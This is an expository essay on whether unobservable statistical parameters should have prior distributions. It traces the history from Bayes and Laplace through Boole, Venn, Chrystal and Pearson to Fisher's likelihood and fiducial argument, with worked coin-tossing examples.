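# Should Unobservable Parameters Have Prior Distributions? The Debate over Priors and Observables in Statistical Inference

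## Parameters, priors and observables

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions from limited data, either about the process that produced the data or about future observations. Most methods start from a mathematical model of how the data arise, and most such models contain parameters, which are numbers that nobody observes, such as the long-run rate at which a coin lands heads. Since the eighteenth century, statisticians have disagreed about whether a parameter may have a probability distribution before anyone looks at the data. Since the 1930s, some have also asked whether inference should concern parameters at all, or only things that can be observed. The two disputes are easy to confuse because they share much of their vocabulary and some of their participants.

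### A coin tossed ten times

Someone tosses a coin ten times and sees seven heads. To conclude anything beyond that, she needs hypotheses about the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) defines a statistical hypothesis as a general statement that fixes a probability for every possible set of data. An example is "Each toss lands heads with probability one half, whatever happened before." A statistical model is a set of such hypotheses. The usual model for the coin has one hypothesis for every number θ (theta) between 0 and 1, under which the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability θ.

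The number θ is the model's parameter. Each hypothesis corresponds to a different value of θ, and no one can observe that value directly in a toss. The result of a toss and the number of heads in ten tosses are observables, because anyone present can see the results and count the heads.

The American statistician Seymour Geisser defined "parameter" more strictly than ordinary usage does. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, Geisser (1975) kept the word for components of a model that nobody could observe even potentially. By that standard, the speed of light and the total income of a town are not really parameters, though many statisticians call them that. Physicists measure the speed of light, if with some error, and a survey could in principle reach every household in the town. The coin's θ is a purer case of a parameter, because no finite number of tosses settles its value, whereas an urn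 of a hundred balls can be tipped out and counted.

If θ has a given value, the probability of seven heads in ten tosses is

120 θ⁷(1 − θ)³,

where 120 is the number of orders in which seven heads and three tails can fall. Statisticians call this expression the likelihood when they hold the data fixed and let θ vary. It equals 0.117 at θ = 0.5, reaches its peak of 0.267 at θ = 0.7, and drops to 0.057 at θ = 0.9. So seven heads in ten would be more than twice as probable with a 0.7 coin as with a fair one. It does not follow that θ is more than twice as likely to be 0.7. The likelihood gives the probability of the data for each θ, it gives no probability of θ, and the area under its curve is 1/11 where a probability distribution would need 1.

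To get from one to the other she needs a prior, a probability distribution for θ that doesn't use these ten tosses. The simplest is the uniform prior, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal width between 0 and 1. Nothing she knows about the coin supports it. She uses it because people usually do or because she is following some rule, and a prior chosen this way is an automatic prior.

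Bayes's theorem then does the rest. The distribution of θ after the data, the posterior, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Since the uniform prior is the same everywhere, the posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and only the scale is missing. For whole numbers a and b, the area under θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ from 0 to 1 is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, which here comes to 7! 3!/11! = 1/1320. The posterior density is therefore

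1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³.

This curve is the Beta(8,4) distribution, where each number is, by convention, one more than the corresponding exponent. Multiplying the density by θ and finding the area with the same formula gives the mean, 1320 × 8! 3!/12! = 1320/1980 = 2/3. Older writers used the name "inverse probability" for this way of reasoning from data back to a distribution over parameters.

Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Comparison of frequentist and Bayesian inference*, calculated that under a Beta(8,4) posterior, θ lies between 0.44 and 0.86 with probability 0.9 and is above one half with probability 0.89. They had also derived the same posterior from a Beta(3,3) prior, which favours roughly balanced coins, and data of five heads and one tail. A reader cannot tell from a posterior alone how much of it came from the data.

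With a Beta prior, each head adds one to the distribution's first number and each tail adds one to the second, as the online mathematics course Mathigon shows. If the tosser of our coin had started with Beta(3,3), her seven heads and three tails would have led to Beta(10,6), with a mean of 0.625 instead of the 0.667 given by the uniform prior. Such differences shrink with more data. In a simulation in QuantEcon's *Two Meanings of Probability*, with θ set at 0.4 and a Beta(0.5,0.5) prior, a thousand tosses led to a 90 per cent interval from 0.384 to 0.435.

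She may care more about the eleventh toss than about θ. If she knew θ, her probability of heads would be θ. She does not know it, so she averages over its possible values, weighting each by its posterior density. For a single toss, that average is the posterior mean, 2/3. More generally, with a uniform prior and h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), here 8/12. Averaging over θ in this way gives a predictive distribution, which is a distribution for observations not yet made.

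The two answers coincide only because the question is about one toss. For heads on both of the next two tosses, averaging θ² over the posterior gives a probability of 6/13, or 0.462, whereas squaring 2/3 gives 0.444. The average is higher because a head on the first of those tosses would be some evidence that the coin favours heads. In *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, Fortini and Petrone (2024) contrast this averaging with standard frequentist prediction, in which the statistician puts a single estimate of the parameter into the model.

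The prior gives a predictive distribution before any data are observed, just as the posterior does afterward. Under the uniform prior, every count of heads in ten tosses, from zero to ten, has probability 1/11. So anyone who adopts that prior for θ also adopts a definite opinion about what she will observe, including that ten heads are as probable as five.

A statistician might report that the posterior mean of θ is 2/3, or that the next toss will land heads with probability 2/3. Only the second statement can be checked by tossing the coin. One toss is a weak check, since a probability of 2/3 allows either result, but a statistician who makes many such forecasts builds up a record. Geisser remarked that a sly client could hold back part of the data and privately score the forecasts against it. Further tosses also provide information about θ, but only through the model, and θ itself is never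 observed and so can't be compared with the statistician's estimate.

### Two meanings of probability

Whether she was entitled to put a distribution on θ depends partly on what she means by "probability". On the frequency reading, the probability of heads is the proportion of heads in a series of tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes two versions of this reading. The first counts actual tosses, so a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. The second uses the value that the proportion would approach if the tosses went on for ever, which avoids that problem but defines probability by a series nobody will ever see.

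This reading works well enough for the results of tosses. The model implies that a coin with θ = 0.7 gives exactly 14 heads in 20 tosses with probability 0.1916. When QuantEcon simulated a million sets of 20 tosses, the fraction with exactly 14 heads was 0.1917.

Relative frequency does not give a useful probability distribution for θ, the coin's probability of heads. If the whole experiment is repeated a thousand times with the same coin, the number of heads varies but θ stays the same. If θ is 0.6, it lies between 0.44 and 0.86 in every repetition, and if it is 0.3, it lies there in none. The only frequency distribution θ can have therefore puts all the probability on its true value, which is unknown. For this reason, a frequentist (someone who defines probability as relative frequency) attaches probabilities to methods. A rule for computing an interval from the data has 95 per cent coverage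 if, over repeated samples, 95 per cent of the intervals it produces contain the true value. Coverage is a property of the rule and does not give a probability for θ.

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe an exception. θ could be a random quantity if someone had picked the coin from a bunch of coins that differ in θ, whereas the acceleration of free fall on earth could not. If a tray holds ninety fair coins and ten that land heads 80 per cent of the time, and someone draws one at random, the prior is a frequency, 0.9 for fair and 0.1 for biased. If the coin then lands heads seven times in ten tosses, the likelihoods are 0.117 for a fair coin and 0.201 for a biased one, and Bayes's theorem gives a probability of 0.16 that the coin is biased. This probability also has a frequency meaning, because if the draw and the tosses were repeated many times, about 16 per cent of the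 cases with seven heads would involve a biased coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is then about 0.55, compared with the 2/3 that came from the uniform prior on the same ten tosses.

The other reading, held by subjectivists, takes probability to be a person's degree of belief. A common way to make this exact is through betting. A person's degree of belief in heads is 2/3 if she regards about 67 cents as the fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and nothing on tails. If she would pay 67 cents for that ticket and 40 cents for the corresponding ticket on tails, she would spend $1.07 on a pair that always returns one dollar. Her prices are coherent if no combination of bets at those prices is certain to lose money, and following the ordinary rules of probability ensures coherence.

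On this reading a fixed θ can have a prior, since people are often uncertain about fixed things. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Christian Robert, in a passage quoted in *Does statistics have an ontology?* (2013), conceded that many Bayesians had confused matters by calling parameters random. Parameters are typically fixed and unknown, they wrote, and "It is the knowledge about these unknowns that Bayesians model as random". Fortini and Petrone make the same point using the example of an urn. The urn's composition is fixed, and the prior distribution describes what a person knows about it. No one drew the composition from that distribution, although the mathematics looks as if someone had.

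Betting does raise a difficulty of its own. A bet on the next toss is settled within seconds, but a bet that θ is above one half may never be settled because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nobody can verify or falsify a statistical hypothesis outright.

### Three separate claims

People who object to priors on parameters, or defend them, tend to move between three claims that do not stand or fall together.

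One claim is that no parameter should get a prior without evidence for that prior. This rules out priors assigned automatically, like the uniform one for a coin of unknown origin, but not all priors. In the tray case, even a strict frequentist will apply Bayes's theorem, and *Statistics, Foundations of* describes the frequentist school as accepting the theorem whenever past frequency data supply the prior probabilities.

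A different claim is that inference should end in statements about observables. On this view, the probability of 2/3 for the next toss is a proper conclusion, while the interval from 0.44 to 0.86 for θ is at best an intermediate step. The claim restricts only the conclusions of an analysis, not what goes into it. Christensen and Johnson (2008) report that Geisser held this view because he thought parameters often do not exist and statisticians introduced them largely for convenience. More recently, Billheimer (2019) takes this view in *Predictive Inference and Scientific Reproducibility*, calling the habit of ending with tests or estimates of parameters "noble, but misguided". Most Bayesian practice accepts both kinds of conclusion. The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* (Gelman, Carlin and colleagues, 2013) counts both distributions for parameters and predictions of new observations among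 the results of an analysis.

Another position is that prior belief cannot be kept out of inference. On this account, anyone who draws a conclusion from ten tosses has relied on some opinion they already held, whether or not they wrote it down as a distribution. This is compatible with the observables-only view, but it conflicts with the demand for evidence behind every prior, because it makes that demand impossible to meet where evidence is lacking.

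The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that prior opinion is unavoidable and that probability belongs to observable events. Geisser came close to the same combination. The fullest method in his 1975 report starts with a prior for the parameter and ends in a predictive distribution, though he was also willing to predict without any prior when little was known. De Finetti could distrust parameters and still put a prior on θ because, as Fortini and Petrone explain, he gave a parameter a probability only as an intermediate step towards the probability of observable events. In the coin example, the uniform prior can be shorthand for an opinion about counts of heads. *Prediction isn't everything, but everything is prediction* (2024) contains a current statement of this position and recommends that students learn to treat the posterior as a stage on the way to the predictive distribution.

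The British statistician R. A. Fisher and the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman rejected priors that lacked support but still made inferences about parameters, using other methods.

Someone could also reject the unsupported prior and still insist on predicting observables. Geisser's report describes one such method, predictive likelihood, which he traces to Fisher and credits in its newer form to two statisticians working independently. For the coin, if the eleventh toss lands heads, there will be eight heads in eleven tosses. Given that total, every arrangement of the heads is equally probable whatever θ is, so the probability that exactly seven fall in the first ten tosses is 120/165, or 8/11. If the eleventh toss lands tails, the total is seven, and the probability that all seven fall in the first ten is 120/330, or 4/11. These two figures add up to more than 1, so they rank the possible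 results of the next toss but are not probabilities of them. They favour heads by 2 to 1, the same odds as the uniform prior gave, but the calculation needs neither a value nor a prior distribution for θ.

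## Bayes, Laplace and their critics, 1763 to 1920

The uniform prior for an unknown chance goes back to Thomas Bayes, an English Nonconformist minister who died in 1761. His friend Richard Price found *An Essay Towards Solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society two years later. In it, Bayes supposed that an event has happened and failed known numbers of times, and sought the chance that its probability in a single trial lies between any two given values. Most earlier writers had reasoned from known probabilities to the results of trials. Diniz and Bellhouse (2022) recount in *Mr. Bayes and the classics* that the physician David Hartley was already calling the reverse question "the inverse Problem" in 1749.

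### The table and the scholium

Bayes imagined a square table so level that a ball thrown on it is equally likely to stop in any two areas of the same size. Someone throws a ball and draws a line through the place where it stops, parallel to one side of the table. She then throws another ball n times and counts how often it stops between that side and the line. The chance of this on each throw is θ, the distance from the side to the line as a fraction of the table's width. Another person, told only the count, must judge where the line is.

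Here a physical process, the throw of W, gives θ its uniform distribution. Posterior probabilities are therefore also frequencies, as they were for the coin drawn from the tray. Over many repetitions of the whole experiment, including the throw of W, θ would be above one half in about 89 per cent of the runs with seven successes in ten throws. R. A. Fisher rejected inverse probability but, according to Aldrich (2008) in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*, never disputed Bayes's calculations.

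The difficulty begins with the scholium, an explanatory note in which Bayes recommended the same rule for any event about whose probability "we absolutely know nothing" before the trials. No one has thrown a ball to fix the chance of such an event. Bayes argued that he had no reason to think it should "rather happen any one possible number of times than another". The number of successes on the table has the same property before anyone throws W, so he thought he could treat the unknown event as if a ball had set its probability too.

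Bayes seems to have started from a simpler assumption. In the letter introducing the essay, his friend Price reports that Bayes first took θ to be as likely to lie in one interval as in any other of equal width. Bayes then worried that not everyone would find this postulate reasonable, and moved his reasons into the scholium.

A. W. F. Edwards in 1978 and Stephen Stigler in 1982 argued that Bayes based the uniform prior on an opinion about the number of successes, which anyone can count. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?*, also rejects the common claim that Bayes argued simply from a lack of reasons to prefer one value of θ. The number of successes is the same whether a statistician works with θ or with θ², so Bayes's argument, on this reading, is not open to Fisher's later objection that a uniform prior on one scale is not uniform on another.

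Statisticians have disagreed about what Bayes meant by probability. He defined it as the value that an expectation ought to have, which resembles the fair price of a ticket, divided by the value of the thing expected. Fienberg reports that Stigler considers this definition subjective. Fisher thought it essentially equivalent to a limiting frequency.

### What equal counts imply

With a uniform prior, the probability of k successes in n trials is the number of orders in which they can fall, multiplied by the area under θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ:

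n!/(k!(n − k)!) × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1).

The result does not depend on k. The table gives the same answer without algebra. All n + 1 throws, including W, are made in the same way, so W is equally likely to take any position in order of distance from the side, from nearest to farthest. The number of successes is the number of throws that stopped nearer to the side than W, so every number from 0 to n is equally likely.

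Murray (1930), in *Note on a Scholium of Bayes*, pointed out that Bayes's argument also needs the converse, that no other prior makes all the counts equally probable. The probability of n successes in n trials is the average of θⁿ over the prior. If the n + 1 possible counts are equally probable, this average must be 1/(n + 1). So the prior's moments, which are the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on, must be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function between 0 and 1 as closely as one likes, so the moments fix the average of every such function, and with it the whole distribution. The uniform distribution has these moments, so it is the only prior that makes all the counts equally probable.

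The condition has to hold for every n. Suppose a tray holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one with θ = 1/2 − 1/√12 (about 0.211) and the other with θ = 1/2 + 1/√12 (about 0.789). If someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice, zero, one and two heads each have probability 1/3. With three tosses, the four possible counts are also equally likely. With four tosses, the counts are no longer equally likely, and four heads have probability 7/36, whereas the uniform prior gives 1/5.

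It is debatable whether giving each possible number of heads the same probability is a good way to express ignorance. For two tosses, the Beta(1/2,1/2) prior, which concentrates probability near 0 and 1, instead makes two heads and two tails each more likely than one of each. Someone might equally say that she has no reason to prefer any sequence to any other, and give each of the four sequences probability 1/4.

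| Opinion before two tosses | No heads | One head | Two heads | Probability of a third head after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior (equal counts) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Beta(1/2,1/2) prior | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/6 |
| Equal sequences | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Anyone who considers all sequences of the same length equally probable, whatever that length, can never learn from the tosses. Her probability for the next head stays at one half after a thousand heads in a row, just as if she were certain that the coin was fair. "No reason to prefer" therefore leads to quite different opinions depending on what one applies it to, and Bayes made a substantive choice in applying it to the number of heads. The encyclopedia entry *Bayes, Thomas* remarks that his argument does not follow from any standard axioms. The argument's merit is that a person can check it against her own opinion about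 counts. Few people would think no heads in a hundred tosses of an ordinary coin as probable as fifty.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same method in 1774, apparently without knowing of Bayes's essay, and others learned of the method mainly through him. Bayes had dealt only with the chance of an event, but Laplace stated a principle for causes in general, under which the posterior for any unknown quantity is proportional to the likelihood. This amounts to giving every such quantity a uniform prior, and Fienberg describes it as the first of many attempts to find a prior that represents ignorance.

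Laplace's best-known result concerns the next trial. After s successes in n trials, the probability of another success is the average of θ over the posterior. This is the area under θˢ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ divided by the area under θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ:

[(s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!] = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which gave 8/12 for the coin's eleventh toss.

The rule also follows, without mentioning θ, if every possible number of heads is equally probable and all orders of the same results are equally probable. De Finetti later built his theory on the second condition, exchangeability. Under both conditions, seven heads in ten tosses have probability 1/11, shared among 120 orders, so each order has probability 1/1320. Eight heads in eleven tosses have probability 1/12, shared among 165 orders, so each order has probability 1/1980. Dividing 1/1980 by 1/1320 gives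 2/3, the probability of a head on the eleventh toss after seven heads in ten.

In 1799 two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, considered an urn with a fixed number of tickets, drawn without replacement, and took every possible number of white tickets to be equally probable. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, shows that they obtained Laplace's rule of succession exactly, however many tickets the urn held. The unknown in their problem is the proportion of white tickets, which someone could find by emptying the urn. So a person can use the rule without believing in an unobservable parameter, though she still has to accept that prior on the number of white tickets.

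Price and Laplace both applied the method to the sunrise, but they answered different questions. Price imagined a person newly arrived in the world, who learns from his first sight of the sun only that such a thing exists. After one return, Price gave odds of 3 to 1 that the chance of another is better than even. These odds are about θ, whose posterior probability of exceeding one half is 3/4. Laplace's rule gives odds of 2 to 1 on the next return itself. Taking history to be five thousand years long, or 1,826,213 days, Laplace put the odds on the next sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. Writers have ridiculed the figure ever since, usually without quoting his next sentence, where he says that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

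A less familiar consequence, and one harder to defend, is that no amount of evidence can make a universal law probable. If the first n trials have all succeeded, the probability that the first N will all succeed is 1/(N + 1) divided by 1/(n + 1), or (n + 1)/(N + 1), which falls towards zero as N grows. On Laplace's figures, the probability that the sun will rise every day for another four thousand years is only about 0.56. Zabell traces the problem to "hidden baggage" in the prior, which gives N successes in N trials a probability of only 1/(N + 1) from the start. In 1919 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed putting some prior probability on θ being exactly 0 or exactly 1. This solves the problem, but the possible numbers of successes are then no longer equally probable.

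### Boole, Venn and Chrystal

In 1854 the English logician George Boole attacked the principle from which Laplace's followers derived equal probabilities. Later called the principle of indifference, it holds that alternatives are equally probable if nothing is known to favour one of them. Zabell considers Boole's criticisms of it among the most telling of the century. The principle gives contradictory answers when the alternatives are divided differently. If the next ball from an unknown urn will be either red or not red, red has probability 1/2, but if it will be red, white or black, red has probability 1/3. Boole also observed that the rule of succession assumes that events in nature resemble draws from an urn, which may be false even if the mathematics is right.

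John Venn's *Logic of Chance* (1866) took probability to be a proportion in a long series of events and denied that repetition alone justifies expecting more of the same. Venn gave examples in which past successes make another success less likely. Drawing aces from a pack is a simple case, since each ace drawn leaves fewer behind. Such cases also count against Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's chief English advocate, who had defended the results of the rule of succession as minimum values that further knowledge could only raise.

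Venn also objected to counting at all when an event has happened only once. He was criticizing the logician W. S. Jevons, who had written that a person who sees a shark accompanied by a pilot fish for the first time should give odds of 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. Venn asked what would count as the same event, for example, whether the fish must swim ahead of the shark, at the same distance, and in the same ocean and season. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, notes that Price had partly anticipated the difficulty by using the first observation only to establish what to count. Jevons's first edition gave the odds as 1 to 1, which is roughly what Price's approach would suggest, and Jevons never explained why he changed them.

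George Chrystal, a mathematician at Edinburgh, criticized inverse probability most harshly, in an 1891 paper for the city's actuaries. The blog post *Chrystal* (2015) reconstructs his argument from quotations in other writers. Chrystal called the laws of inverse probability "a useless appendage to the first principles of probability" and wanted them "decently buried out of sight". He argued that an actuary who gives a man of twenty a probability of 59/97 of reaching sixty is stating a proportion among many such men, not describing anyone's state of mind.

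Chrystal's examples do not support him. In one, a bag holds three balls, and bags with zero, one, two and three white balls are equally common. Two balls are drawn and both are white. Chrystal put the chance that the third is white at 1/2, because the two kinds of bag still possible are equally common, but the chance is 3/4 by his own definition of probability as a long-run proportion. Among 1,200 such bags, 300 of each kind, all 300 with three white balls will yield two white draws, but only about 100 of the 300 with two white balls will. The third ball is therefore white in 300 of those 400 cases. The rule of succession also gives 3/4.

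In another example, five balls are either all black or all white, with equal probability. Someone adds a white ball, then draws a ball at random and finds it white. Chrystal said the chance that the original five were white was still 1/2, but it is 6/7. John Govan answered him in 1893 with a nearly identical pair of bags, and added that no one whose life depended on the guess would hesitate.

In both examples Chrystal stipulated the prior probabilities, so he was attacking Bayes's theorem in cases where even a frequentist can accept it. Boole's objection is more serious because it concerns cases where nothing supplies those probabilities.

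Fisher later credited Boole, Venn and Chrystal with the decline of inverse probability. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, examined the writings of the period and found that the method, at least in modified form, stayed respectable until the 1920s. Aldrich adds that Zabell doubts whether the critics ever produced the "decisive criticism" that Fisher attributed to them. One reason the method survived, according to Fienberg, is that nobody had yet worked out a systematic alternative. Some users also made the method more flexible. Urquhart (2005), in *2 problems in the foundations of statistics*, recounts that in 1889 the actuary G. F. Hardy proposed choosing from the whole family of Beta priors, so that a prior could reflect what the user knew.

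### Pearson's question about further trials

Karl Pearson, who led the statistical laboratory at University College London, accepted Laplace's method but thought that experience should help to determine the prior. In 1920 he returned to Bayes's problem in a paper on what he called the fundamental problem of practical statistics. The problem, which Hinkley (1976) quotes in *On Predictive Inference*, is to find the probability that an event will occur r times in m further trials, given that it has occurred p times in n trials and that we have no prior knowledge of how frequent it is in the whole population.

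Bayes had asked about the probability of the event in a single trial, which nobody observes. Pearson's data and his answer are both counts. With a uniform prior, and with s for the successes already seen, the answer is

[m!/(r!(m − r)!)] × [(s + r)!(n + m − s − r)!/(n + m + 1)!] × [(n + 1)!/(s!(n − s)!)].

When m and r are both 1, this reduces to the rule of succession. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, it gives a probability of 6/13 for two heads in the next two tosses (as already found), 16/39 for one head and 5/39 for none.

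Hinkley distinguished two readings of the question. If the event has a true frequency θ in the population, then r successes have a true but unknowable probability, which a statistician could try to estimate. Pearson and Fisher instead wanted to know how credible each value of r is, given the trials already made. Hinkley found that statisticians had largely ignored the question since 1920 and concentrated on inference about parameters.

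## Fisher and Neyman reject priors on parameters, 1921 to 1937

R. A. Fisher's break with inverse probability grew out of a quarrel with Karl Pearson. In 1915 Fisher worked out how the sample correlation coefficient varies from one sample to another. The coefficient, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely two quantities, such as the heights of fathers and sons, rise and fall together. Two years later Pearson and several colleagues wrongly accused Fisher of using Bayes's method with an unsuitable prior, and proposed their own. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, quotes Fisher's 1921 reply. Their prior had turned a sample correlation of 0.600 into an estimate of 0.462, just 0.002 above the value they had assumed to be most probable. Fisher wrote that the result depended "almost wholly upon the preconceived opinions of the computer" (the person doing the sums).

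### The hypothetical infinite population

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, argued against inverse probability in general and described what statisticians should do instead. He said they should reduce a mass of data to a few numbers that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. To do this, they imagine an infinite population, described by a few parameters, and treat the data as a random sample from it. Ten tosses of a coin, for example, are a sample from all the tosses that the same coin could produce under the same conditions.

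For Fisher, a probability was a proportion in a hypothetical infinite population. If a die has probability one sixth of landing on five, then exactly one sixth of an infinite number of throws would be fives, provided the die stayed in its original condition. The statement doesn't imply an exact number of fives in any six million real throws, and it isn't false just because a real die would wear out.

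Fisher's parameters are therefore strictly unobservable, since the population they describe is hypothetical. He accepted this and counted estimating them among the main problems of statistics. He complained that statisticians obscured the problem by using one word, such as "mean", for both the unknown value in the population and the figure calculated from the sample. He thought this confusion was the main reason inverse probability had survived. He objected to giving a parameter a probability distribution when nobody had evidence for one.

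### Fisher's objections to the uniform prior

Fisher read Bayes's problem as a question about frequencies. Suppose there are many populations with different proportions p of successes. Someone draws n individuals from each and keeps only the populations whose samples contain exactly x successes and y failures. The problem is to find how p is distributed among the populations kept. That depends on how common each value of p was at the start, which the samples do not reveal. Aldrich notes that in 1921 Fisher had called such a problem indeterminate unless one knows the "statistical mechanism" that produces the different values of p. Bayes's table is such a mechanism, but his scholium extended the uniform prior to cases without one.

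Fisher thought it absurd to go from complete ignorance of p to exact knowledge of its distribution. Anyone who adopts the uniform prior asserts, for example, that p is below 0.1 with probability exactly 0.1.

He also showed that ignorance does not lead to a single answer. Nothing obliges anyone to measure the unknown chance by p. Fisher proposed an angle θ instead, running from −90° to 90° and defined by

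sin θ = 2p − 1.

Each value of p corresponds to one value of θ, so a person who knows nothing about p knows nothing about θ either. By Bayes's reasoning she could as well give θ the uniform prior. To see what this implies for p, differentiate the definition, which gives cos θ dθ = 2 dp. Since cos²θ = 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p), it follows that

dθ = dp/√(p(1 − p)).

Equal steps in θ are therefore unequal steps in p, and a prior that is uniform in θ is the Beta(1/2,1/2) prior for p. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood pˣ(1 − p)ʸ gives two different posteriors for the same p from the same data:

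- uniform in p: proportional to p^x (1 − p)^y
- uniform in θ: proportional to p^(x − ½) (1 − p)^(y − ½)

| | Uniform in p | Uniform in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that p is below 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Posterior mean of p after 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.682 |
| Posterior mean of p after 0 heads in 10 | 0.083 | 0.045 |
| Posterior mean of p after 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.6996 | 0.6998 |

After ten tails in a row, a uniform prior for p makes a head on the next toss almost twice as probable as a uniform prior for θ does. The choice hardly matters after a thousand tosses, but Fisher objected on principle. A uniform prior for p implies a density proportional to cos θ for the angle θ, which no one starting from θ would have chosen to represent ignorance.

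Fisher also made Boole's point that prior probabilities depend on how the alternatives are divided. If every alternative gets equal probability, splitting one of two hypotheses in two by a distinction that has no bearing on the data doubles the odds on it. He argued that to justify any such division, one would have to know that our universe had been drawn at random from an infinite collection of universes, with each hypothesis true in a known fraction of them.

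The change of scale refutes the claim that ignorance alone determines a prior. It is a weaker objection to the argument from equally probable counts that Edwards and Stigler found in Bayes's scholium. Aldrich observes that Fisher never described this argument. A subjectivist can also reply that her prior describes her beliefs, and that she will convert it correctly to any scale. Fisher would have answered that her beliefs were not frequencies and so not probabilities.

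### When Fisher allowed a prior

Fisher accepted Bayes's theorem when the population had itself been drawn at random from a "super-population" of known composition. Fisher (1930) wrote in *Inverse Probability* that the calculation is then "a perfectly direct argument" and does not really deserve the name of inverse probability.

Animal breeding provides real cases. In mice, the gene for black fur is dominant over the gene for brown. If both parents carry one gene of each kind, a third of their black offspring are pure black and two thirds are hybrids. Someone mates one of these black offspring with a brown mouse and gets seven young, all black. A pure black mouse would always give that result, and a hybrid would give it with probability 1/128. The probability that the mouse is pure is therefore

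(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/128) = 64/65.

Mendel's laws supply the prior here, and by the time of Cox (1958), statisticians seemed generally to agree on using Bayes's theorem in such cases. Such cases are rare, though, and Fisher's 1925 textbook dismissed them as trivial. *Inverse Probability* traced the error to a further step, in which someone who does not know the super-population assumes that its distribution is constant. *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference* (2022) likewise says that Fisher opposed uniform priors that represent ignorance but accepted priors that summarise real knowledge.

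### Likelihood as a separate measure

Anyone who rejects inverse probability has to explain what we can learn about a parameter from data. Fisher thought that Boole, Venn and Chrystal had not done this, and that this was why the method had lasted so long. He wrote that it would be a "staggering falsity" to claim that we can learn nothing about the parameter, however much data we have.

Fisher's first alternative to inverse probability was likelihood. His method of maximum likelihood estimates a parameter by the value that makes the data most probable. He admitted in 1922 that he had originally based the method on inverse probability, but he now separated the two. Comparing the likelihoods of two parameter values needs no prior and gives the same result on any scale for the parameter. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, the likelihood is greatest at p = 0.7, or equivalently at the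 angle whose sine is 2p − 1 = 0.4.

Earlier users of inverse probability had often reached the same estimate by taking the peak of the posterior from a uniform prior. Fisher explained this as two arbitrary choices cancelling out. Both the location of a density's peak and the meaning of "uniform" depend on the scale, but using the same scale for both always gives the maximum of the likelihood. Someone who instead uses a prior uniform in θ and finds the peak of the density in p gets 6.5/9, or 0.722.

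Likelihoods cannot be added the way probabilities can. Fisher compared the likelihood of "A or B" to "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which nobody can give without knowing which man is meant. By 1930 he was nonetheless calling likelihood a numerical measure of rational belief, on a par with probability. A person uses probability to express her expectations about a sample when she knows the population, and likelihood when she knows the sample and wants to learn about the population.

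### The fiducial argument

In the same 1930 paper, Fisher claimed that some parameters could have probabilities after all, without a prior. The idea came from E. J. Maskell, a biologist who worked with him at the Rothamsted agricultural station. Fisher's main example was again the correlation coefficient.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation in a normal population, and r the correlation in a sample of only four pairs of measurements. For each ρ there is some value that r exceeds in exactly 5 per cent of samples. When ρ is 0 this is easy to find, because with four pairs r is then equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and so it exceeds 0.9 in one sample out of twenty. F. E. Allan calculated the values for other correlations from Fisher's formula of 1915:

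| True correlation ρ | Value that r exceeds in 5 per cent of samples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.462 | 0.969 |
| 0.762 | 0.990 |
| 0.905 | 0.996 |

Fisher then read the table from right to left. If a sample gives r = 0.99, the corresponding ρ is about 0.765, which he called the "fiducial 5 per cent value". The true ρ can be lower than this only if r is in the top 5 per cent of its distribution, which happens once in twenty samples. "In this sense", Fisher concluded, ρ has a probability of 1 in 20 of being less than 0.765. Repeating the calculation for 1 per cent, 10 per cent and so on gives a whole distribution for ρ, the fiducial distribution.

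The words "in this sense" qualify Fisher's claim. He granted that with some prior for ρ, Bayes's theorem might give a probability of 10 per cent, not 5, that ρ is below 0.765 when r is 0.99. He saw no contradiction, because the two figures refer to different sets of cases. The 10 per cent is a proportion of populations whose samples gave an r of exactly 0.99, while the 5 per cent is a proportion of all samples, each with its own r and its own fiducial value. On this reading, the fiducial statement describes how often a method errs, and Zabell finds little in the 1930 paper that anyone would dispute today.

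Fisher went a step further, which Dawid (2020) identifies in *Fiducial inference then and now*. Let u be the proportion of samples that would give a correlation no greater than r if ρ were the true value. Before the sample is drawn, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever ρ is. Fisher assumed that this still holds once r is known. Since r is then fixed, u can vary only if ρ does, so ρ acquires a distribution. Dawid points out that ordinary probability theory does not justify the assumption. He also quotes the American statistician L. J. Savage, who called the fiducial argument "a bold attempt to make the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian eggs".

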